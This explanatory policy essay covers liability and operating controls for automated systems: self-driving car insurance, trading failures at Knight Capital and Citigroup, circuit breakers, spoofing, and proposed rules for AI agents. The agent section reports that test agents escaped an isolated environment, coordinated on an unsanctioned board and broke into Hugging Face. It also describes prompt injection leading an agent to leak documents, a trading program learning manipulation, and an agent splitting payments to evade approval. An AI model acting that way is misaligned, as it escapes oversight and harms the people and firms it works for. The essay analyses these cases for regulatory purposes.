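Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to pay the people injured, who don't have to prove that the car was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. No one has been able to use this system yet, because the government hasn't authorised any self-driving cars.

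The Act lets an insurer refuse to pay an owner who made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install a safety-critical update, but the insurer must still pay other victims. The insurer also owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if the accident happened only because that person carelessly let the car drive itself.

Insurers are better placed than victims to pursue a claim against a manufacturer. Suppose a software fault causes 1,000 crashes that each do £5,000 of damage, and an expert investigation costs £200,000. No single victim would pay for the investigation, but an insurer with a fifth of the market has £1 million at stake. The British system therefore keeps some pressure on the party at fault, unlike American no-fault laws, which block many lawsuits.

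But the insurer still has to prove its case against the manufacturer, and may decide to raise premiums instead. Higher premiums for one model could discourage people from buying it, which would give the manufacturer a reason to fix the fault, though a weaker one than having to reimburse the insurer.

Some carmakers have volunteered to pay for crashes involving their automated systems. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, though Volvo has yet to sell such a car. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes its Drive Pilot system caused on certain highways at limited speeds. In 2025 BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking in China. These promises reassure buyers, but they mostly cover easy conditions, where crashes are rare or minor. Manufacturers would often be liable for a defect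 anyway, so owners mainly benefit by not having to prove one.

### Did lawsuits make the cars safer?

Tesla has fixed some of what the *Benavides* victims complained about. Lawsuits may have added to the pressure, but a regulator's involvement or criticism from safety investigators explains each change at least as well. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to check drivers' attention in May 2021, only a month after the family sued and four years before the verdict. In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation, it recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and to suspend drivers who repeatedly ignored them. It stopped using the name Autopilot for its cars in California in early 2026, when the DMV was threatening to suspend its licence to sell them over misleading marketing.

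An older kind of defect provides better evidence. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. An engineer working for her parents' lawyer discovered that General Motors had changed the ignition switch without changing its part number. The company settled in 2013, but the discovery helped bring about a recall of some 2.6 million cars the next year. General Motors' compensation fund eventually linked the faulty switches to 124 deaths. The lawsuit uncovered a defect that regulators had missed, though the company had settled earlier cases over it without a recall.

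Tesla has usually settled before trial. Genesis Mendoza Martinez died in California in 2023 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a parked fire truck at about 70 mph. A judge ruled that his family could argue that the name Autopilot and Elon Musk's claims about it were misleading. Tesla then settled the case confidentially, so no jury will decide whether they were misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

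Tesla also settled with the daughter of Johna Story, a 71-year-old who was killed by a Model Y in 2023 while helping to direct traffic on an Arizona highway. The driver was using Full Self-Driving, and sun glare had already caused other cars to crash there. This settlement did not keep the safety problem hidden, because NHTSA had begun its own investigation. The agency found other crashes in which the system failed to detect that its cameras had poor visibility, and Tesla said it had changed the cameras on older cars, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

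Settlements are still good for many victims, who get their money years sooner and avoid the risk of losing. Companies must report serious crashes to NHTSA even if they settle, but a settlement can keep other engineers from seeing the internal emails and test results that would show why the crash happened and whether the company had foreseen it.

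## Algorithmic trading controls

Algorithmic trading is a good test of how much a fast, certain financial penalty can achieve by itself. When a firm's trading software goes wrong, the firm starts losing its own money within seconds and no court has to be involved, whereas the verdict against Tesla came six years after the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of trading in American-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. In late July, Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange program that would begin on August 1.

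The router still contained code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The 2012 update then reused the software flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag was safe only if all eight of the router's servers had the new code, but a technician missed one and nobody checked the work.

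Starting at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Engineers tried to fix the problem during trading by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then started running Power Peg too.

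In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

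### A rule that was already in force

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, had applied to Knight since 2011. It requires brokers to have pre-trade controls that block duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers also have to describe their controls in writing and review them regularly, and the chief executive has to certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. Brokers set the limits themselves, but the controls must be "reasonably designed".

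Knight checked orders before they entered the router but did little to check the orders that left it. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate that morning, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second. Staff could watch the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

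When the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 another trading system ran on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. The following March, its chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but did not certify that it complied.

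Knight agreed to pay a $12 million fine in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The firm's losses over the 45 minutes were about 38 times as large.

Knight had this much to lose and still didn't have a second technician check the update. This doesn't show that financial incentives don't work, because firms that were more careful for fear of such a loss did not make the news. But Shavell's case for liability depends on the firm knowing its own risks better than a regulator does. Nobody at Knight knew that Power Peg could still run, and a larger penalty would not have changed that.

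The rule didn't prevent the failure either. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate only after they had failed, and a rule that regulators enforce only after a disaster works much like liability. An automatic limit would have been more useful. If the router had stopped when Knight's unwanted positions reached $100 million, it would have run for about 40 seconds. Assuming losses grew in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

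### How the controls work

A price collar blocks orders that are too far from the current price. If a share costs $20 and the collar is 5%, the software rejects any offer to buy it for more than $21. This stops a trader from accidentally bidding $200 instead of $20, but it may not catch a fault that sends many small orders, because the collar moves with the price. Ten successive rises of 5% would take the share to $32.58. Knight had a 9.5% collar, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which were meant for the opening auction and which Knight had received before the market opened.

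Order-size limits cap the number or value of shares in one order. Suppose the limit is $1 million, and a customer wants to buy $500,000 of shares. The software splits the order into 100 pieces of $5,000. If a fault makes it send 10,000 pieces instead, the firm buys $50 million of shares, even though each piece is far below the limit. The software must also add up the pieces and stop at $500,000, as the counter in Power Peg once did. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial regulators across the European Union, expects firms to check both the original order and this running total, according to its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

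Capital limits, like the $100 million one above, cap the total a firm has at risk across all its orders. They catch errors that aren't visible in any single order, but they have to be high enough to allow trading on the firm's busiest ordinary day.

A message throttle caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a program can send in a given time. With a throttle of 100 messages a second, Knight's router could have sent at most 270,000 orders in 45 minutes. But the router normally handled about 1% of all US share trading, so Knight might have needed a much higher throttle. A related control pauses a strategy after a set number of trades, perhaps 50, until a person restarts it.

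Exchanges can also limit a trader's order-to-trade ratio. A program that sends 10,000 orders and makes 50 trades has a ratio of 200. If the exchange allows a ratio of 100 and charges one cent for each order above that limit, the trader pays $50 for the 5,000 excess orders. The charge discourages traders from flooding the exchange with orders they don't expect to fill. It would not have stopped Knight, because Knight's orders resulted in millions of trades.

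A kill switch cancels all of a firm's waiting orders. If a program has sent 10,000 orders and 4,000 have already traded, the switch cancels the other 6,000, but the firm still holds the shares it bought. Unless the switch is automatic, someone has to decide to use it. Knight Capital had no clear guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system, and its engineers looked for the cause while its order router kept trading.

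### The flash crash of 2010

Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake. But its trades also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10% while making up over half the trading in them, so other people bought or sold at the wrong price. Such harm can affect a whole market, and damages for it are very hard to recover in court.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5% to 6% in a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, traced the fall to an investment company that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When fast traders began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, volume rose and the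 algorithm sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

Some shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60% away from their levels shortly before. An investor who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but one who sold a $40 share for $18 did not, and lost $22.

That investor would have struggled to sue anyone. Selling a lot of futures is legal. In 2015 American prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, but economists still disagree about how much he contributed. Regulators with access to the trading records could not settle the cause in five years, so one shareholder had little chance of proving it. American and English courts also generally don't let people recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger, partly because one mistake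 could lead to an almost unlimited number of claims.

Damages would also be a poor measure of the harm, because whoever bought the $40 share for $18 gained about as much as the seller lost. The larger harm to society may be that investors trust the market less and traders become less willing to buy when prices fall, and nobody can sue over that.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed the value into the quantity field, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

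Citigroup had far more controls in place than Knight, and most of the order never reached an exchange:

| Stage | Value of the order |
|---|---|
| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the first hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Passed to the algorithm that would trade it over the day | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the algorithm was running | $163 billion |
| Actually sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

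A hard block is a limit that a trader cannot override, while a soft block is a warning the trader can dismiss. When a Citigroup trader entered an order by mistake, the system produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without noticing the mistake, and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then, Citigroup had sold about 24 times as much as intended.

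One hard block rejected orders for more than $2 billion of a single company's shares. The average order in the basket was for about $1.3 billion, so it would have passed. Citigroup later lowered the limit to $250 million. There was no hard block on the basket's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's bank supervisor, describes a block on total value as the primary control against such errors.

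Human monitoring failed as well. The usual team was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. Another team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and that team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

An index of large European companies outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes. Nordic markets fell further. Stockholm's main index briefly lost almost 8%, and FStech's *Citigroup fined by German regulator for 2022 ‘fat fingers’ trading error* describes it as particularly affected.

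Citigroup lost $48 million because it sold shares too cheaply. That money went to the buyers, and people who happened to sell their own shares at the same low prices in those minutes got none of it. Trading losses can therefore punish a careless firm, but they don't compensate the people it harmed.

Regulators had to show only that Citigroup's controls were inadequate, without identifying those people. In May 2024 the two British authorities fined the firm £61.6 million. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, imposed a further fine of €12,975,000 (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). The fines totaled about $92 million, nearly twice Citigroup's trading loss.

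The fines came two years after the crash, but the Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and the bank had been fixing them. Through regular supervision, the regulator found the general weakness but not the missing limit on the London desk. Citigroup tested each system separately, and a test that followed an absurdly large order through every system would probably have revealed the missing limit.

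### Pausing the market

Controls inside one firm cannot stop a fall that many firms cause together, so exchanges have controls of their own. American exchanges pause all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls too far below the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, they would stop for 15 minutes at 5,580, a fall of 7%, and again at 5,220, a fall of 13%. At 4,800, a fall of 20%, they would close for the day. (After 3:25 p.m., only the last of these applies.)

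Since 2013 individual American shares have also had "limit up-limit down" bands. For most large companies, trades must stay within 5% of the average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. These bands would have stopped people from selling a $40 share for $18 within a few minutes, as they did in 2010.

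A five-second pause seems to have helped in the 2010 crash. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the index futures, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The pause gave human and automated buyers time to return, although prices might have recovered soon anyway.

Findings on longer pauses are less consistent. In 1994 Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar price changes without a halt. On the first full day of trading after a halt, prices were 50% to 115% more volatile than in the comparison cases. Most of those halts followed company news, which may have caused some of the later volatility. A 2020 ESMA study of automatic halts in Europe found that prices became less volatile afterwards, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

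Circuit breakers can also speed up the fall they are supposed to stop. If traders expect trading to halt when prices fall to a certain level, they may rush to sell before then. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016 China began pausing trading for 15 minutes when its main index fell 5%, and closing the market for the day when it fell 7%. The two limits were so close together that traders had good reason to sell as soon as the pause ended. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, and the government suspended the system.

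The American limits are further apart. They stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, and a review by exchanges and trading firms found no significant magnet effect. The share-by-share bands had worked less well on August 24, 2015, when they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of other shares. Traders were reluctant to trade a fund when they couldn't tell what its holdings were worth, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

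These results suggest that wide limits and short pauses are safer than narrow limits and long pauses. A pause is also more useful when the cause is a faulty program than when it is bad news, because a 15-minute pause doesn't change the news.

### Charging for orders

Charges for excessive orders have had side effects. In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began billing trading firms partly by the number of messages they sent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that messages fell by about 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. On a share with a 2-cent gap, the increase is less than a fifth of a cent, but it makes nearly every trade slightly more expensive, including trades by people who don't use algorithms.

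The gap widened because much of the traffic came from market makers, firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell. They have to update their offers whenever prices change, so they send many more orders than they trade. Sylvain Friederich and Richard Payne found that trading also became harder in Milan after the exchange there introduced an order-to-trade charge the same month.

In 2012, Oslo's exchange also began charging traders who placed more than 70 orders per trade, and Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found no harm to the market. A likely reason is that Oslo didn't count certain orders that helped other traders, such as those that stayed available for at least a second. The rule therefore more closely targeted the behavior regulators wanted to discourage, though traders who stay below the ratio of 70 can still send many useless orders.

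### Europe's rules for the whole life of an algorithm

The EU regulates trading software from its first test onwards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires firms to test an algorithm separately from live trading and have a designated person approve it. They must then introduce it with cautious limits on how much it can trade and in how many markets. For every material change to the software, they must record who made it, who approved it and when.

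Firms also need pre-trade controls, live monitoring and a kill switch. They must run stress tests to show that their systems can process twice as many messages as on their busiest day of the past six months. Every year they assess whether they comply with the rules and write a report on their findings.

RTS 6 might have prevented Knight's failure by requiring someone to approve the update and test it for unintended behaviour. But the code was missing from one of eight servers, and a test on a separate computer would not have shown that. An annual self-assessment also depends on the judgement of the people who write it, and Knight's staff had assessed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the American rule.

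Citigroup's error happened while RTS 6 was in force in the EU and similar rules applied in Britain. In 2024 ESMA and national regulators reviewed how firms used pre-trade controls. Most firms had them, but ESMA found their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". It responded with the briefing of February 2026, which is not binding.

Under the briefing, regulators should not count a limit as a hard block if a trading desk can override it, and they should expect that traders cannot avoid a hard block by splitting an order. ESMA recommends requiring traders to take a deliberate step to dismiss a soft block, such as retyping the order. Citigroup's trader would probably have noticed the mistake while retyping the order.

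Firms still choose their own limits, based on how they trade and how much risk they accept. That makes sense, because a limit that suits a large bank would be useless for a small fund. But a firm setting a limit considers mainly its own potential losses, while other investors bear much of the harm from a crash. ESMA does not prescribe a maximum order size, so a firm with generous limits can still comply.

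A firm that uses someone else's software remains fully responsible under RTS 6. Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reported that BaFin fined Citigroup's German company even though it had outsourced its monitoring to London. Under this rule, regulators don't have to work out which firm in a chain made the mistake. Before signing a contract, the trading firm also has a reason to demand test results and a way to switch the software off.

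### Rules written before AI traders

Neither RTS 6 nor the broader law behind it specifically addresses AI, and the EU's AI Act does not currently treat trading algorithms as high-risk. ESMA therefore applies the existing rules to AI. Because compliance staff must have a general understanding of how a firm's algorithms work, ESMA concludes that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. This may be difficult for a firm that uses a large neural network.

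Testing is also harder when software keeps learning. Suppose a firm retests a program whenever an update changes the size of its trades by more than 5%. If weekly retraining makes the trades 1% larger each time, no update requires a test, but after 20 weeks the trades are 22% larger. ESMA warns firms about small changes that add up, and lists retraining as a reason to consider a new test.

Pre-trade controls have the advantage of not requiring anyone to understand the AI model. AI often produces a buy or sell signal, which conventional software then turns into orders. A price collar can block a bad order whether it came from a typing error or a neural network.

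But limits on each firm don't prevent many firms from selling at once. If 50 firms each let an AI agent sell up to $100 million of futures, and all the agents react to the same news in the same way, they could sell $5 billion together. That is more than the investment company sold in 2010, and every firm would be within its limit. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this danger in June 2026. She said the Bank was working with other institutions to simulate which design choices make agents act alike, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank was also considering whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models.

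The danger is still mostly in the future. Breeden said firms were using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that human traders did not expect agents to replace them soon, though they have an obvious interest in that being true. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still repeated the warning about agents that respond to similar information.

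### The rule the CFTC withdrew

In November 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, a set of detailed requirements for futures trading. It would have required trading firms, their brokers and exchanges to use specified types of pre-trade controls. Some firms that traded only their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. Firms would also have had to keep their source code available for the CFTC and the Justice Department to inspect without a subpoena.

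The case for the proposal was that a faulty algorithm can do damage before anyone outside the firm notices, so the firm needs its own controls. Requiring them at several levels also makes one mistake less likely to get through. Investigators could use source code to see what a program was supposed to do, which might have been useful after a failure like Knight's.

Trading firms objected most strongly to the inspections, because their code is often their most valuable asset and a leak could ruin them. The CFTC revised the plan in 2016 so that the commissioners would have to approve an inspection, but critics still thought this gave too little protection. Inspectors might also learn little from code alone, since Knight's failure depended on which version was on which server.

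In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew Regulation AT. That December it voted three to two to adopt three principles instead. They require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The CFTC's chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that exchanges were better able to keep up with technology. The two dissenting commissioners objected that the principles required little of exchanges beyond what they already did.

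Tarbert's argument is strongest against rules that fix a number, such as a maximum of 100 messages a second. It is weaker against Regulation AT, which named types of control and let firms and exchanges set the limits. Price collars, for example, are just as useful now as they were in 2015. Exchanges also can't see a firm's activity elsewhere. If four exchanges each allow a firm to have $50 million at risk, it can risk $200 million in total without breaching any limit. Only the firm or its broker can easily check the total. Principles for exchanges are therefore reasonable as an addition to controls inside firms, but not as a replacement.

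### When nobody intends to manipulate the market

Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Suppose a share costs $50.00 and a spoofer wants to buy 100 shares at $49.95. The spoofer offers to sell 10,000 shares at $50.02. Other traders see the large offer, expect the price to fall and lower their prices. The spoofer buys the 100 shares and cancels the large offer, often within a second.

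Congress banned spoofing in American futures markets in 2010. The ban depends on whether the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it. Cancelling is otherwise legal, and traders cancel the great majority of orders on American exchanges, mostly because prices have changed.

Prosecutors can prove intent when a person designed the scheme. In 2015 a Chicago jury convicted Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the ban on spoofing. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that used large orders as decoys. Trading records supported that testimony. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, about 36% of Coscia's small orders resulted in trades, compared with only 0.08% of his large orders.

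Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao, but the case against him was harder to prove. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped them. Thakkar had built what Sarao ordered, and to convict him the jurors would have had to agree on what he knew about the software's purpose.

A learning algorithm may manipulate a market without anyone having planned it. If a firm trains a program only to make a profit, and placing and cancelling large orders is profitable, the program may learn to do it. In a 2020 market simulation by the researcher Takanobu Mizuta, a program found that its most profitable strategy was a form of manipulation, although he had not taught it to manipulate prices. The developer of such a program intended to make money, which is legal, and it makes little sense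 to ask what the program intended.

Intent becomes easier to prove if the firm notices the pattern and lets the program continue, so a ban that requires intent gives firms a reason not to look for such patterns. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation partly avoids this problem. It covers orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and regulators can fine a firm without proving that it meant to mislead anyone.

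Zheng (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, concludes that rules should target specific trading behaviour rather than set uniform limits on volatility or turnover. The paper simulated three types of learning trader using hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. Manipulators caused the fewest episodes of market stress, but theirs lasted longest, while traders who followed the crowd caused frequent, short ones. However, a regulator would have to identify manipulators from their orders, whereas Zheng decided in advance which traders were manipulators by choosing what to reward them for.

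An operating rule could avoid the question of intent, for example by making every order stay open for at least half a second. That would expose spoofers to the risk that someone accepts their large offers. It would also hurt honest market makers. If a market maker offers shares at $50.00 and news raises their value to $50.05, faster traders can buy the shares before the market maker is allowed to cancel, and it loses 5 cents a share. Market makers would protect themselves by charging more, as they seem to have done in Canada.

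A better approach might be to treat a pattern like Coscia's as evidence of spoofing unless the firm can explain it. Exchanges already have the data to compare how often a program's large and small orders trade. A market maker could show that it cancelled orders because prices had moved. A firm whose program had learned to spoof would have to retrain it or switch it off, whether or not anyone had intended it to spoof.

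## Operating rules for AI software agents

A broker can check every order a trading algorithm sends because the orders all contain the same few details, such as a share, a price and a quantity. Software agents built on language models do more varied work. The same agent might answer a customer's email, delete old files and pay a supplier, and no single checkpoint covers all three actions. Governments have started to write operating rules for these agents, but most of the rules are still advice or bills that have not passed.

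### Which rules bind and which advise

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore launched in January 2026, advises companies that use agents to assess the risks and limit an agent's powers before using it, restrict it to approved services, and have a person approve its work at set checkpoints. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, describes the framework as the first of its kind. Companies don't have to follow it, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that they remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A claimant might therefore cite the framework against a company that ignored it.

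The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties cover only the uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who can borrow money. A company that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep logs and have competent people oversee it. The company must also suspend the system once it has reason to think the system may be dangerous. Reed and colleagues read this last duty as absolute, and most of the others as duties to take care. The EU planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but it has postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts, the new date is August 2028.

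The Act classifies systems by what people use them for rather than by how freely they act. It will therefore impose many duties for a program that only ranks job applicants and hardly any for an agent that can spend a company's money on stationery.

The United States has no federal law specifically on AI agents, but members of Congress proposed several in 2026, and an incident that July made the subject more urgent. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

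Three of the bills would work quite differently:

- The AI AGENT Act covers agents that shop, post or manage accounts for people on platforms with more than 50 million American customers. The discussion draft, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would make platforms admit these agents. In return, the companies that offer the agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agents would owe duties to their users. Warner formally introduced the bill on July 21.
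- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding, identifying, monitoring and shutting out agents. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). For everyone else, the standards would be guidance.
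- The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to shut down their models.

None of the three appears to have passed. The table lists the main conduct rules and where they come from.

| Rule for the agent | Main sources and their status |
|---|---|
| Say that it is an AI | EU AI Act (binding since August 2026); a US labelling bill |
| Carry a verifiable identity | AI AGENT Act and Stop Rogue AI Act (bills) |
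| Stay within granted permissions | AI AGENT Act (bill); Singapore's framework (advice) |
| Keep to spending and rate limits | AI AGENT Act, for requests to platforms (bill) |
| Get human approval at set points | Singapore's framework (advice) |
| Keep activity logs | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses (from December 2027); AI AGENT Act and Stop Rogue AI Act (bills) |
| Stop on command | EU AI Act, for high-risk uses (from December 2027); AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |

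### How each rule would work

The easiest rule for an agent to follow is to disclose that it is an AI. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table can do this in its first sentence. *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) announces a bill that would require chatbots in the United States to make this disclosure. But the restaurant can't learn from the disclosure whom to call if the agent books many tables and nobody comes.

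For that, the agent needs a verifiable identity. It could carry a digital credential that a website checks against a register before letting it in. Under Warner's draft, a company could register by attesting that it complies, and the FTC or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate the registration. A dishonest company might therefore operate for months before anyone looked closely. The credential must also be traceable to someone who is legally responsible. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent has permission to log in, but not who answers for it or whether that person had the authority to send it.

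Permissions limit what an agent can reach. A user might give it access to their calendar but not to their bank account. Warner's draft would require this authority to be limited in scope and revocable, and an agent could not pass it to another company's agent without the user's express permission. Permissions don't help much if the agent can bypass them, as OpenAI's agents did by exploiting weaknesses in Hugging Face's software. They also can't prevent misuse of access the agent is supposed to have. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent mistakes them for its user's. An agent allowed to send email might then send its user's private documents to a stranger without exceeding its permissions.

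A rate limit caps how often an agent can act. Warner's draft would let platforms set reasonable thresholds for agents' requests and charge a fee for requests that exceed them, much as some stock exchanges charge for excessive orders. The draft doesn't include a spending cap in its list of agents' duties, though it would let the FTC set special terms for sensitive services.

Human approval is the most direct safeguard, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a company has 200 agents that each ask for approval 30 times a day, answering at a minute per request takes 100 hours a day, or more than 12 full-time employees. If the staff spend only a few seconds on each request, they will probably approve nearly everything, as Citigroup's trader did when he dismissed hundreds of warnings at once. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. It makes more sense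 to require approval only for actions the company can't undo, such as deleting the backup of a file rather than a file that has one.

Logs are useful only if they are complete and the agent can't alter them. The standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act would cover tamper-proof logs, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Warner's draft requires real-time records but lets users tell the agent to delete them. Deleting them protects the user's privacy but could destroy evidence needed by someone the agent has harmed.

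The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to stop a model, suspend accounts and shut the system down completely. It would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. But a developer can't switch off a copy of its model that someone has downloaded, and stopping an agent isn't always safe. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database could leave doctors without a complete set in either database. Developers therefore have to plan how an agent stops, just as Waymo has to plan where its cars stop.

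### A purchasing agent with a $500 limit

Suppose a hotel uses an agent to buy supplies, and the agent can't make any payment above $500 without the manager's approval. The hotel's payment software enforces the rule by holding larger payments.

This rule prevents some expensive mistakes. If the agent orders 100 cases of wine instead of 10, the manager sees the $9,000 bill before the money leaves the account. The rule would also catch a fraudster's invoice for $4,800. It delays a sensible $900 order for towels too, but the manager can approve that in a minute.

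However, 20 payments of $450 also come to $9,000, and none of them needs approval. The agent might split the order because it has to restock by Friday and the manager is away. A fraudster who knows the limit might send 20 small invoices. Or the wine merchant might bill for each delivery separately. The payment software can't distinguish between these cases. An agent making one $499 payment every second could spend almost $1.8 million in an hour, provided the hotel had that much.

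The hotel could forbid the agent to split payments to avoid approval, but someone would have to work out why it split them. It would be simpler for the software to treat all payments to one supplier within a week as a single payment. That would catch the wine payments, but not a fraudster who uses 20 company names. A daily cap on everything the agent spends without approval would catch both.

The cap also delays useful work. Suppose the agent's unapproved purchases cost $100 each. In a month with 20 working days, they come to $1,500 a day on 12 quiet days, $2,500 a day on six busy days and $5,000 a day on two days when the hotel restocks, for a total of 430 purchases. Once the agent reaches its cap, further purchases wait for the manager, and each delayed purchase costs the hotel $5 in delay and staff time.

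| Daily cap | Purchases that wait each month | Monthly cost of waiting | Most the agent can waste in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $3,000 | 40 | $200 | $3,000 |
| $2,000 | 90 | $450 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | 230 | $1,150 | $1,000 |

Lowering the cap from $5,000 to $3,000 costs $200 a month and saves $2,000 each time the agent goes wrong for a whole day, so it is worthwhile if that happens more than about once in ten months. Lowering it from $2,000 to $1,000 costs another $700 a month and saves $1,000 each time. That would be worthwhile only if the agent failed in at least seven months out of ten, and the hotel should stop using an agent that fails that often.

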